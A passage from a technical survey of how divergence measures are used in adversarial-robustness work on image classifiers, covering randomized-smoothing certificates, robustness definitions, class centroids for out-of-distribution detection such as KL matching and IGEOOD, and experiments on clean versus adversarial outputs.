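To guarantee a label, one also needs an upper bound on how far any permitted attack could move the output. Running PGD doesn't supply one, because a stronger attack might move the output further. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, get the upper bound by adding random noise to the image. They measure the change with the Rényi divergence, a family with an adjustable order α > 1:

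$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)^\alpha$$

It approaches KL(q‖p) as α approaches 1, and higher orders put more weight on classes whose probability rises by a large factor. Their threshold uses a kind of average of p₁ and p₂, which with s = α − 1 is

$$M = \left(\tfrac12\,p_1^{-s}+\tfrac12\,p_2^{-s}\right)^{-1/s}$$

An output q whose top class differs from that of p must satisfy

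$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p) \ge -\log\big(1+2M-(p_1+p_2)\big)$$

As α approaches 1, M approaches the geometric mean √(p₁p₂), and the bound approaches the KL threshold above. At α = 2, M is the harmonic mean, and the threshold is 1.159 for the clean cat and 1.246 for the weak attack.

The classifier uses randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. Here p is the distribution of votes, which can be quite different from a softmax output. For example, a network that gives cat a probability of only 0.55 on every noisy copy still labels them all cat, so the vote is unanimous.

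Suppose the attacker's change to the image has ℓ₂ length L, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Without noise, the original and the altered image are simply two different points. With noise, each becomes a cloud of possible images, and the clouds overlap. The Rényi divergence between them is

$$\frac{\alpha L^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

whatever the direction of the change. Labelling the noisy images can't increase this divergence, by the data processing inequality, so it also bounds the divergence between the two vote distributions. If the bound is below the threshold, the winning label has to be the same. This holds for any network, since the argument uses nothing about the network except the votes.

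Setting the bound equal to the threshold and solving for L gives a certified radius, within which no attack can change the label. α can be chosen to make this radius as large as possible. For votes of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the best α is about 1.45, and the radius is 1.11σ. Li and colleagues used σ = 100/255 on CIFAR-10, which makes the radius 0.43 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. An attack that changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255, the limit most CIFAR-10 results use, has an ℓ₂ length of 1.74, four times the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks up to that limit.

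More noise increases the radius for a given set of votes, but it also makes the network's labels less accurate and the votes closer. On CIFAR-10, with a network trained to be stable under noise, the method classified 80.5 per cent of clean images correctly and guaranteed 65.6 per cent accuracy against changes of length 36, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale. The best earlier provable defence in the comparison had 68.8 per cent clean accuracy and guaranteed 58.7 per cent. On MNIST, at a length of 1.58, that earlier defence guaranteed more (74.6 against 69.0 per cent), though its clean accuracy was much lower. The true vote shares are unknown, so the guarantee relies on a cautious low estimate of p₁ and a high one of p₂, and holds only with a stated confidence. Hayes drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image to make these estimates.

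The Rényi certificate is not the best available for Gaussian noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, proves a tight one,

$$L = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On the same votes it gives 1.34σ. Li and colleagues concede the point, and answer that their own argument extends more easily to other kinds of noise and other ways of measuring the attack. The divergence argument loses ground because it guards against every vote distribution within a certain divergence of p, including many that no shift of the image could produce.

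Hayes extended the method to general ℓ_p norms and found that the certified radius on images becomes negligible for large p. As p increases, the norm gives more weight to the largest single changes, and the per-pixel cap of 8/255 corresponds to the limiting case, p = ∞.

Divergences remain useful when the exact calculation is too hard. In *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) take upper bounds on one or more f-divergences as given and search for the vote distribution, within those bounds, that leaves the top class with the smallest lead over the runner-up. If that lead is not negative, the label cannot change within those bounds. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) apply this method to attackers who can corrupt the training data as well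 as the test image. Their defence randomly subsamples the training set and adds noise to images and labels. This produces a mixture of too many distributions for the usual exact calculation to be practical, but they can bound the divergence of each component separately and combine the bounds.

### Bounded divergence as a definition of robustness

If a bound on the divergence protects the label, one might define robustness by the bound itself. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, do this for randomized classifiers, which draw a label at random from a distribution m(x) instead of always returning the top class. "The label must not change" is a poor requirement for such a classifier, since its label can change between two runs on the same image. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized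 classifiers to adversarial examples*, require instead that, for every image x and every change δ within the budget ε,

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; D\big(m(x),\,m(x+\delta)\big) \le \tau$$

where D is a chosen divergence and τ a tolerance. The 2019 version is a little looser and lets a small share of images break the rule.

An ordinary classifier is a special case that puts all its probability on one label. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (2019) points out that if D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 otherwise, the definition reduces to the usual one about labels. Total variation takes these same values on one-label distributions, which is one reason Pinot and colleagues consider it the natural choice for classification. They also use the Rényi divergence because it is easier to compute for noise, and a bound on it implies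 a bound on total variation.

When the tolerance τ limits total variation, no set of labels can gain or lose more than τ in probability, so an attack can lower the classifier's expected accuracy by at most τ. If the randomized classifier is made deterministic by always taking its most probable label, that label is safe whenever p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2τ, the same total-variation threshold as before. For the clean cat, the label is safe at any tolerance up to 0.41.

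Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attacker can then change the label only where the classifier was already inaccurate. This is too strong unless τ is small. Suppose τ is 0.40 and the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.85 for the right class and 0.10 for the runner-up. The lead is 0.75, less than the required 0.80, but few people would call the classifier inaccurate there. The definition also doesn't require correct answers. A classifier that gives every class the same probability on every image satisfies it with τ = 0.

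In their experiments, they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and reported over 82 per cent clean accuracy, with a guaranteed accuracy of 45 per cent against changes of ℓ₂ length 0.5. They say the guarantees are insufficient beyond that length. The 45 per cent figure also deserves some caution, because the plotted guarantees combine the total-variation bound with a KL-based bound in which the paper prints σ where its own proof has σ². The printed version is too favourable when σ is below 1.

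### Robust accuracy and robust ratio

One can also keep an ordinary classifier and measure the share of images for which no change within the budget moves the probability of the predicted class by more than a bound b. Lyu, Jin and Das (2024) call this share the robust ratio in *Is it the model or the metric*.

They compared the robust ratio with robust accuracy on three deepfake detectors (Meso4, Meso4Inception and ResNet34), which classify a face as real or fake. The test set had 7,680 images, half of them fake, spread evenly over six demographic groups, plus five two-second videos for each group. They attacked the detectors with PGD, Goodfellow et al.'s one-step gradient attack, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error. They computed the robust ratio at tolerances from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01.

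Robust accuracy was similar for all three detectors under every attack, on both images and videos. The robust ratio differed between detectors, and the differences depended on the tolerance. Lyu and colleagues plot these results without giving scores, so the finding is better evidence that the two measures can disagree than of how much they usually disagree. The ratio rose more steadily with the tolerance on videos than on images. Lyu and colleagues suspect this is because the perturbation builds up from frame to frame, but they didn't test this, and the video results come from only 30 short clips.

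With two classes, the total variation equals the change in one class's probability, and the threshold for a label change is p₁ − 0.5. The robust ratio can therefore disagree with the label. An image that goes from 0.99 fake to 0.60 fake keeps its label but fails the robust ratio at every tolerance used. One that goes from 0.51 to 0.49 changes its label but passes at a tolerance of 0.02. At the largest tolerance, 0.2, passing guarantees an unchanged label only if the detector gave its predicted class a probability above 0.70 on the clean image.

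The robust ratio also does not measure whether the detector's answer is right. A detector that always answered "fake" with the same probability would have a robust ratio of 100 per cent at every tolerance, but a robust accuracy of 50 per cent on this test set. The definition covers every change within the budget, but the experiment used only three attacks, so the measured ratios are upper limits on the true ones.

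## How can one distribution summarise a whole class?

To judge whether an output is typical for a cat, one needs a single distribution that represents the outputs of cats in general. Nielsen (2010), in *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality*, defines the centroid of a set as the point with the smallest average divergence to its members. For N outputs $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(N)}$ from one class and a divergence D, the class centroid is

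$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(p^{(n)}, c\big)$$

Different divergences give different centroids for the same outputs. A classifier might produce these outputs for three clean photographs of cats: (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for an ordinary one, (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) for a blurry one and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for a very clear one.

| Divergence minimized | Centroid (cat, dog, truck) |
|---|---|
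| KL(output‖centroid) | (0.793, 0.180, 0.027) |
| JS divergence | (0.836, 0.138, 0.026) |
| KL(centroid‖output) | (0.891, 0.083, 0.025) |
| Fisher–Rao distance | (0.900, 0.080, 0.020) |

The dog probability falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom, so "the centroid of the cat class" means little unless we specify the divergence.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

With the output first, KL splits into a cross-entropy and an entropy, a decomposition that Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, uses for a related purpose:

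$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,c) = -\sum_i p_i\log c_i - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The cross-entropy is linear in p. Averaging it over all the outputs therefore gives the cross-entropy of their arithmetic mean, m, and the average divergence becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(n)}\,\|\,c\big) = \mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,c) + H(m) - \frac1N\sum_n H\big(p^{(n)}\big)$$

Only the term KL(m‖c) depends on c, and it is zero when c = m. The centroid is therefore m, the plain average of the probabilities, class by class.

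With the centroid first, the same kind of rearrangement leads to a geometric mean. Let $g_i$ be the geometric mean of the outputs' probabilities for class i, and let G be the sum of the $g_i$, which is at most 1. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(c\,\|\,p^{(n)}\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(c\,\|\,g/G\big) - \log G$$

The minimum is at c = g/G, the geometric mean rescaled to sum to 1. For the three cats, the geometric means are 0.761, 0.071 and 0.022, which add up to 0.854. Dividing each by this sum gives the third row of the table.

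The rescaled geometric mean g/G is also the softmax of the mean logits at temperature T. The log-probability of class i in image n is $z_i^{(n)}/T$ minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every class. Averaging over images gives the mean logit divided by T, minus a constant that cancels in the rescaling. Someone who averages logits before applying the softmax has therefore chosen KL(centroid‖output), perhaps without meaning to. Averaging after the softmax corresponds to KL(output‖centroid).

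The JS centroid has no such formula. Nielsen computes it with the concave–convex procedure, which suits a quantity made of a convex part and a concave part. For output distributions the average JS divergence to c is, up to a constant,

$$\frac1N\sum_n H\!\left(\frac{p^{(n)}+c}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(c)$$

Entropy is concave, so the first term is concave in c and the second is convex. Each round replaces the concave term with its tangent at the current c and minimizes the result exactly. The tangent of a concave function never lies below it, so no round can increase the average divergence. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the new centroid is the geometric mean of the midpoints between each output and the current centroid, rescaled to sum to 1. Starting from the arithmetic mean of the three cat outputs, the cat probability rises from 0.793 to 0.811, 0.822 and 0.828, and settles at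 0.836.

### The spread of a class

Setting c = m in the formula for the average KL leaves

$$\text{spread} = H(m) - \frac1N\sum_n H\big(p^{(n)}\big)$$

The mean KL divergence from the outputs to their arithmetic centroid equals the centroid's entropy minus the outputs' mean entropy. For the three cats, it is 0.589 − 0.448, or 0.141 nats. It is zero only when all the outputs are identical, and it can't exceed log K because that is the highest entropy a distribution over K classes can have.

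The centroid's entropy is the sum of how unsure the network is about a typical image and how much its outputs differ from one image to the next. You can't tell from the centroid alone how much each contributes.

The ordinary cat is 0.043 from the centroid, the blurry one 0.213 and the very clear one 0.168. The very clear cat is almost as far away as the blurry one because divergence from the centroid also grows when an output is more confident than usual.

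For two outputs, the spread is their JS divergence. *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances* (Nielsen, 2021) defines JS divergence as the smallest possible average divergence to a common centre, and generalizes this definition. This minimum is called the information radius.

The formula also covers outputs from outside the class. If $q^{(1)},\dots,q^{(N)}$ are the outputs for attacked cats, with arithmetic mean $\bar q$, their mean KL to the clean centroid c is

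$$\frac1N\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(n)}\,\|\,c\big) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,c) + \text{spread of the attacked outputs}$$

A large average distance from the clean centroid can therefore mean that the attack moved all the outputs together, scattered them, or did both.

### Which outputs go into the average

Anyone computing a centroid has to choose a divergence and decide which images belong to the class. They can group images by true label or by the network's predicted label, and can include all of them or only those the network classifies correctly.

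Suppose a fourth cat photograph gets the confidently wrong output (0.0002, 0.9898, 0.01). Grouping by true label puts it with the other cats, which moves the arithmetic centroid to (0.595, 0.382, 0.023) and the geometric centroid to (0.384, 0.545, 0.071). The geometric centroid now favours dog, although three of the four outputs favour cat, because the logarithm of 0.0002 is so far below those of the other three cat probabilities that this one image outweighs the rest.

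Grouping the images by predicted label puts the fourth photograph with the dogs, where its output looks quite ordinary, and leaves the cat centroid as it was. Every output in a group then has the same top class, so the arithmetic and geometric centroids do too. Using only correctly classified images drops the photograph from both groups. A cat centroid based on true labels summarises the network's outputs for pictures of cats, including those it misclassifies, while one based on predicted labels summarises its outputs for all pictures it classifies as cats.

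*Igeood* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) summarises each class using training images grouped by their true labels. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) instead uses validation images, which the network did not train on, grouped by their predicted labels. Networks usually fit their training images more closely than new ones, so a training centroid tends to be too confident, and ordinary new images look less typical than they are. Validation data avoids this problem, but there is usually less of it. CIFAR-10, for example, has 5,000 training images per class but only 1,000 test images per class.

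### KL matching

Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to detect unfamiliar inputs, images that show none of the network's classes. The standard method was to flag an image when its highest class probability is low. They argue that this works poorly with hundreds of classes, because many classes look alike. A network may divide its probability between two similar classes on an ordinary image, which lowers the top probability and makes the image look unfamiliar. Because the usual confidence of predictions varies between classes, they proposed comparing each output with what is normal for a class.

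Their method, KL matching, begins by running the network on validation images and sorting them by predicted class, with no need for true labels. It averages the output distributions in each group to give a template $d_k$ for class k. For a new image with output p, it then computes the KL divergence to every template and keeps the smallest:

$$\text{score}(p) = \min_k\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,d_k)$$

A high score marks the image as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the templates as the typical shape of each class's outputs. Each template is an arithmetic mean, so it is also exactly the centroid for the direction of KL divergence they use.

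Suppose the cat template is the arithmetic centroid (0.793, 0.180, 0.027), and the dog and truck templates are (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). A photograph of a boat, with output (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), is 0.768 from the cat template, 0.683 from the dog template and 0.888 from the truck template, so its score is the smallest of these, 0.683. The ordinary cat scores 0.043 and the blurry one 0.213.

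An output that gives cat a probability of 1 scores −log 0.793, or 0.232, slightly more than the blurry cat's score. A completely certain cat output can't score higher than this, whatever the picture shows, which limits the method when an attack produces a confident wrong answer.

Hendrycks and his co-authors tested KL matching on a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared it with the maximum probability and with their own alternative, MaxLogit, which flags an image when its largest logit is low. They measured each method by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

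| Unfamiliar images | Maximum probability | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Two-valued pixel noise | 89 | 98 | 93 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 80 | 79 | 99 |
| Textures | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| LSUN scenes | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| Places365 scenes | 79 | 83 | 79 |

Averaged over the six rows, KL matching scores 88.8 per cent, MaxLogit 87.3 and maximum probability 83.8. (The paper gives 85.2 for maximum probability, which doesn't match its own rows.) KL matching's lead over MaxLogit comes from the blobs. On the three sets of photographs, it averages 81.0 per cent, against 82.3 for MaxLogit and 78.0 for maximum probability. With a network trained on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, KL matching and MaxLogit both average 85.8 per cent, ten points above maximum probability.

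KL matching does better on another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on whether the images with the highest scores are unfamiliar. On the same three sets of photographs, KL matching averages 44 per cent and MaxLogit 30. With the Places365 network, though, the two score nearly the same on photographs.

Hendrycks and his co-authors judged the two methods about equally good and recommended MaxLogit, which needs no extra data. They don't say whether any of the ordinary images in the test were also used to make the templates. If some were, the results would slightly overstate how well KL matching works, because those images would have helped shape the templates.

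KL matching also scales poorly with the number of classes, K. It uses K templates of K probabilities each, so storage and computation grow with the square of K. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes this as no problem at 1,000 classes but prohibitive at tens of thousands. For the roughly 22,000 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, the templates would contain nearly 500 million numbers.

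Later comparisons have mostly used KL matching as a baseline for newer methods. *ViM* (2022), whose method also uses the network's internal features, reports an average AUROC of 90.91 per cent on four difficult sets with one network. That is 4 per cent ahead of the best of its baselines, which included KL matching.

Many of the test images that are supposed to be unfamiliar show objects from the ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several popular test sets and found such objects in 25.6 per cent of those from Textures and 59.5 per cent of those from a widely used selection of Places. A detector that correctly treats such an image as familiar is marked wrong, so the small differences on photographs in the table above may not mean much. Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean set, NINCO, of 5,879 individually checked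 images in 64 classes, and ran eleven detectors on it, including KL matching. Many did not consistently improve on maximum probability, the baseline that KL matching was meant to replace.

### Fisher–Rao centroids

IGEOOD, a method by Gomes and his co-authors, also detects unfamiliar inputs, but it uses the Fisher–Rao distance. It summarises each class by a centroid, the distribution with the smallest mean Fisher–Rao distance to the outputs of that class's training images. The search for the centroid uses gradient descent on its logits, which start at 1 for the class itself and 0 for the rest. Once the training logits are stored, the search takes about a second for CIFAR-10 and 11 seconds for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

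Because the distance is not squared, this centroid behaves like a median, so a few badly wrong training images have limited influence on it. In the example with three cats, the centroid is exactly the ordinary cat's output, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), because the other two outputs lie in nearly opposite directions from it and their pulls largely cancel. Moving the blurry cat further out along the same path wouldn't change this centroid, but it would change both KL centroids.

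The centroids represent their classes well, at least for classification. When Gomes and colleagues classified inputs by the nearest centroid instead of the most probable class, the accuracy of six networks changed by at most 0.02 percentage points.

For detection, they found that the sum of an output's distances to all the centroids worked slightly better than the distance to the nearest one, which KL matching uses. A small sum, rather than a large one, marks an image as unfamiliar, because a confident output is close to one centroid and far from all the others, while an uncertain output is at a moderate distance from them all. If each centroid put all its probability on its own class, an output with all its probability on one class in a ten-class problem would have a sum of 9π, or 28.3, and a uniform output would have a sum of 25.0.

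The sum is therefore closer to a measure of confidence than of typicality, and in this idealized case it fails to detect uncertainty between two classes. Suppose an output divides its probability between cat and dog, in any proportion. Its distances to those two centroids add up to π, because the two angles are complementary, and its distance to each of the other eight is π. The sum is 9π, or about 28.3, whether the output puts all its probability on one of the two classes or splits it evenly. Real centroids are less extreme, so in practice the sum would vary somewhat with the split.

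Gomes and his co-authors tested two kinds of network, DenseNet and ResNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it rejected. Using only the network's outputs, IGEOOD rejected 51.6 per cent on average, against 44.9 for maximum probability and 51.1 for the best competing method. Its half-point lead over that method is very small given the standard deviation of about 24 points across tests.

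They also swapped Fisher–Rao for KL, both in finding the centroids and in scoring. These are the average percentages caught with DenseNet:

| Network trained on | Fisher–Rao, sum | KL, sum | Fisher–Rao, nearest | KL, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| SVHN | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 62.3 |

With sums, the choice of divergence changes the result by at most 0.6 points. With the nearest centroid it changes the result by more, but neither divergence is always better. The case for Fisher–Rao over KL in this task is therefore weak. Adding information from the network's hidden layers made far more difference. A version of IGEOOD that used this information, tuned only on ordinary and adversarial images, caught 79.5 per cent on average.

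### What averaging hides

A centroid can be very different from every output it summarizes. In a ten-class problem, for example, an attack on the cat images might send them evenly to the nine other classes. Each attacked output gives a probability of 0.991 to its wrong class and 0.001 to each of the other nine classes, including cat. Every output is highly confident, and the mean entropy of the outputs is about 0.07 nats.

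The arithmetic centroid gives cat 0.001 and each of the other classes (0.991 + 8 × 0.001)/9, or 0.111. Its entropy is about 2.20 nats, close to the maximum of log 10, or 2.30. The attack has made the network confidently wrong in nine different ways, but the centroid alone doesn't show this. It would be exactly the same if the network were undecided between the nine wrong classes and gave every attacked cat the output (0.001, 0.111, …, 0.111).

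The spread distinguishes the two networks, since it is 2.13 nats for the confidently wrong one and zero for the undecided one. That is a good reason to report it next to any centroid. Switching to the geometric mean doesn't help, because that centroid is also nearly flat, with 0.049 for cat and 0.106 for each of the other classes.

Grouping by predicted label can hide the attack. Suppose the clean outputs are just as confident, with 0.991 on the right class, and the attack affects all ten classes as it affects the cats. Every attacked image classified as a dog then has the same output as a clean image of a dog. The clean and attacked centroids are identical for every predicted class, even though the network misclassifies every attacked image.

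Averaging also affects comparisons between clean and attacked images. One can average the outputs on each side and measure the divergence between the two centroids, or measure the divergence for each image and average the results. For arithmetic centroids and any f-divergence, the first number can never exceed the second:

$$D_f(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q) \le \frac1N\sum_n D_f\big(p^{(n)}\,\|\,q^{(n)}\big)$$

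This property is called joint convexity, and it follows from Jensen's inequality. Fix a class i and give image n the weight

$$w_n = \frac{q_i^{(n)}}{N\,\bar q_i}$$

These weights sum to 1, and the weighted average of the ratios $p_i^{(n)}/q_i^{(n)}$ is exactly $\bar p_i/\bar q_i$. Since f is convex, its value at the average ratio is at most the average of its values:

$$f\!\left(\frac{\bar p_i}{\bar q_i}\right) \le \sum_n w_n\, f\!\left(\frac{p_i^{(n)}}{q_i^{(n)}}\right)$$

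Multiplying both sides by $\bar q_i$ turns each weight into $q_i^{(n)}/N$, and summing over the classes gives the result.

In the ten-class example, the KL divergence between a clean cat's output and its attacked version is 6.83 in either direction. Between the centroids, it is 6.79 with the clean one first and 4.70 with the attacked one first. The difference of 2.13 between 6.83 and 4.70 is the spread of the attacked outputs. In the earlier example, where an attack swaps the outputs of a cat and a dog, the average KL over the pairs is 1.98, but the divergence between the centroids is zero.

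A large divergence between centroids is therefore good evidence that individual outputs moved a long way, but a small one is compatible with any amount of movement. The inequality holds even without a record of which clean image each attacked image came from. The centroids don't depend on the pairing, so their divergence is at most the average divergence under the pairing that makes that average smallest.

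The guarantee covers KL divergence in both directions, JS divergence, total variation and squared Hellinger distance, but not the Fisher–Rao distance or the unsquared Hellinger and JS distances. For example, suppose an attack leaves one image's output at (1, 0, 0) and moves another's from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Softmax outputs can get arbitrarily close to these values. The Fisher–Rao distances for the two images are 0 and π, which average 1.57, but the clean and adversarial centroids, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), are 2.09 apart.

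## How far apart do clean and adversarial inputs look in experiments?

In experiments, the distance between clean and adversarial inputs ranges from almost zero to the distance between two different classes. It depends on the perturbation budget, the attack and which network's outputs are compared. Kou, Lee and colleagues made early measurements with class centroids in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (2019). Crawford and colleagues later measured how far an attack on one network moves the outputs of other networks trained in the same way.

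### Randomly altered digits

Kou and her co-authors studied a defence that randomly alters each image before classifying it, to try to break the attacker's perturbation. Their main alteration was pixel deflection, which replaces a randomly chosen pixel with another from the same neighbourhood and repeats this a set number of times. They made 100 altered copies of each MNIST digit and ran them through a small network, which gave them 100 output distributions per image.

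They then built a smoothed histogram for each of the ten classes. For an image of a 6, one histogram shows how the probability of class 0 varied over the 100 copies, another shows how the probability of class 1 varied, and so on. The distance between two images is the JS divergence between their histograms for the same class, averaged over the K classes:

$$d(x,x') = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathrm{JS}\big(h_{x,j},\,h_{x',j}\big)$$

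Each histogram $h_{x,j}$ describes a collection of outputs, so the divergence between two histograms can behave quite differently from an output divergence. Suppose a network gives one image a cat probability of 0.5 on every copy, and gives another image 0 on half the copies and 1 on the rest. Both images have the same average cat probability, but their cat histograms hardly overlap, so the JS divergence between the histograms is close to its maximum of 0.693.

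The distance also stops growing once the histograms no longer overlap. With no alteration, all 100 copies of an image are identical and each histogram is a single bump. At the smoothing width of 0.05 that Kou and colleagues chose for their defence, the clean cat's histogram is about 0.47 from the weak attack's and 0.46 from the strong attack's, even though the JS divergences between the outputs are 0.126 and 0.494.

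They made four comparisons for each digit, all of which use centroids. Here a centroid is the plain average of the images' histograms.

| Comparison | What it measures | As the number of deflections grows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean–clean, same digit | average distance from each clean image to the clean centroid | starts low and rises |
| Adversarial–adversarial, same digit | average distance from each attacked image to the attacked centroid | starts high and falls |
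| Clean–adversarial, same digit | distance between the clean and attacked centroids | falls |
| Clean–clean, different digits | average distance from the digit's clean centroid to those of the other nine | falls more slowly |

Kou and her co-authors kept only the clean images that the network classified correctly and the attacked images that it misclassified. Before any deflections, the clean outputs therefore agreed, while the attacked ones were spread over various wrong classes. At 300 deflections, the distance between different digits was still larger than the spread of clean images within a digit. At 800, which is more than the 784 pixels in the image, all four distances had converged and the differences between digits were lost.

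The alteration mostly doesn't undo the attack, even though the clean–adversarial distance falls. At 300 deflections, a majority vote over the copies classified 87.6 per cent of the clean images correctly, but only 17.1 per cent of the attacked ones. The distance falls partly because the alteration pushes some clean images into wrong classes, often the same ones as the attacked images. The distance also compares only centroids, so it can be small even when individual images are far from their attacked versions.

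The histograms keep some information that the vote discards. When Kou and her co-authors trained a random forest on clean histograms alone as a second classifier, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent on clean digits but only 32.8 per cent on attacked ones. The researchers left testing against an attacker who knows the whole defence to future work, which is a serious omission for a defence based on random alterations.

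### Features and bugs

Crawford and her co-authors wanted to know why an attack succeeds. Their measure builds on a theory from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which treats a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

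$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. It might be a faint texture pattern that helps distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs but that an attacker can reverse without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so networks learn non-robust features too. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this also explains transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. Two networks trained on the same task are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will work on both.

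The best-known evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from training on images that look mislabelled. The researchers perturb a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, label it "cat", and do the same for the whole training set. A new network trained on these pictures classifies ordinary, correctly labelled images far better than chance, so the perturbations must carry information about real cats.

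When Crawford and her co-authors repeated this on CIFAR-10, the new network correctly classified 62.0 per cent of ordinary test images when the target classes were random, and 33.4 per cent when each target was the next class on the list. Guessing would get 10 per cent right. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses the same design on medical classification tasks and finds such features there too.

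The figure for random targets somewhat overstates the case. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that weak traces of robust features in the perturbations account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy. In the next-class version, what a person sees in the picture consistently predicts the wrong label, so robust features can't explain a network's success on ordinary images. The 33.4 per cent from that version is therefore more convincing than the 62.0 per cent from random targets.

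There are also adversarial examples that carry no such information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built them by having the attack fool one network f while ten retrained networks $f_i$ keep giving the true label. The attack minimizes

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big]$$

At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack fooled its target network on 98.6 per cent of images, but it produced the intended label in a freshly trained network on only 0.8 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD. A network trained on relabelled images from this attack scored 2.5 per cent on clean images, while one trained on ordinary PGD examples scored 23.7 per cent. The first network had learned to classify images by what they showed, so it gave clean images the shifted labels.

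In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They took the failure to transfer as further evidence that transfer and features are linked. Crawford and her co-authors adopt this link as a working assumption. They call adversarial examples that don't rely on features of the data "adversarial bugs", and use outputs from retrained networks to look for them.

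### Measuring movement in retrained copies

Write $\tilde f$ for the average output of the four retrained copies of the attacked network. The score for a clean image x and its adversarial version x′ is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance and $\rho_{y,y'}$ is its average value between clean images of the original class y and the adversarial class y′.

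Suppose the copies typically give clean cats (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and clean dogs (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), which are 0.634 apart in JS distance. If an attack moves the copies' average output from the clean cat to q = (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), a distance of 0.355, it scores 0.355/0.634, or 0.56. An attack that moves the output to r = (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) scores 1.11, slightly above the 1 that an ordinary dog scores. An attack that exploits a weakness found only in the attacked network scores near 0.

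The ensemble has to exclude the attacked network, because every successful attack changes that network's output by definition. If the strong attack moved the attacked network from p to r and had no effect on the four copies, the average over all five would still move to (0.724, 0.258, 0.018) and the score would be 0.27. Over the four copies alone it is zero. (The printed formula numbers the ensemble members from 0, which is also the attacked network's number, but the experiments use four additional networks.)

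The attacks use 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong class, and the analysis covers only those that succeed. The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-50 network are as follows, with the last three columns giving the percentage of successful attacks that score below each cut-off:

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy (%) | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5 | 23.1 | 51.4 | 64.3 |
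| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 14.5 |
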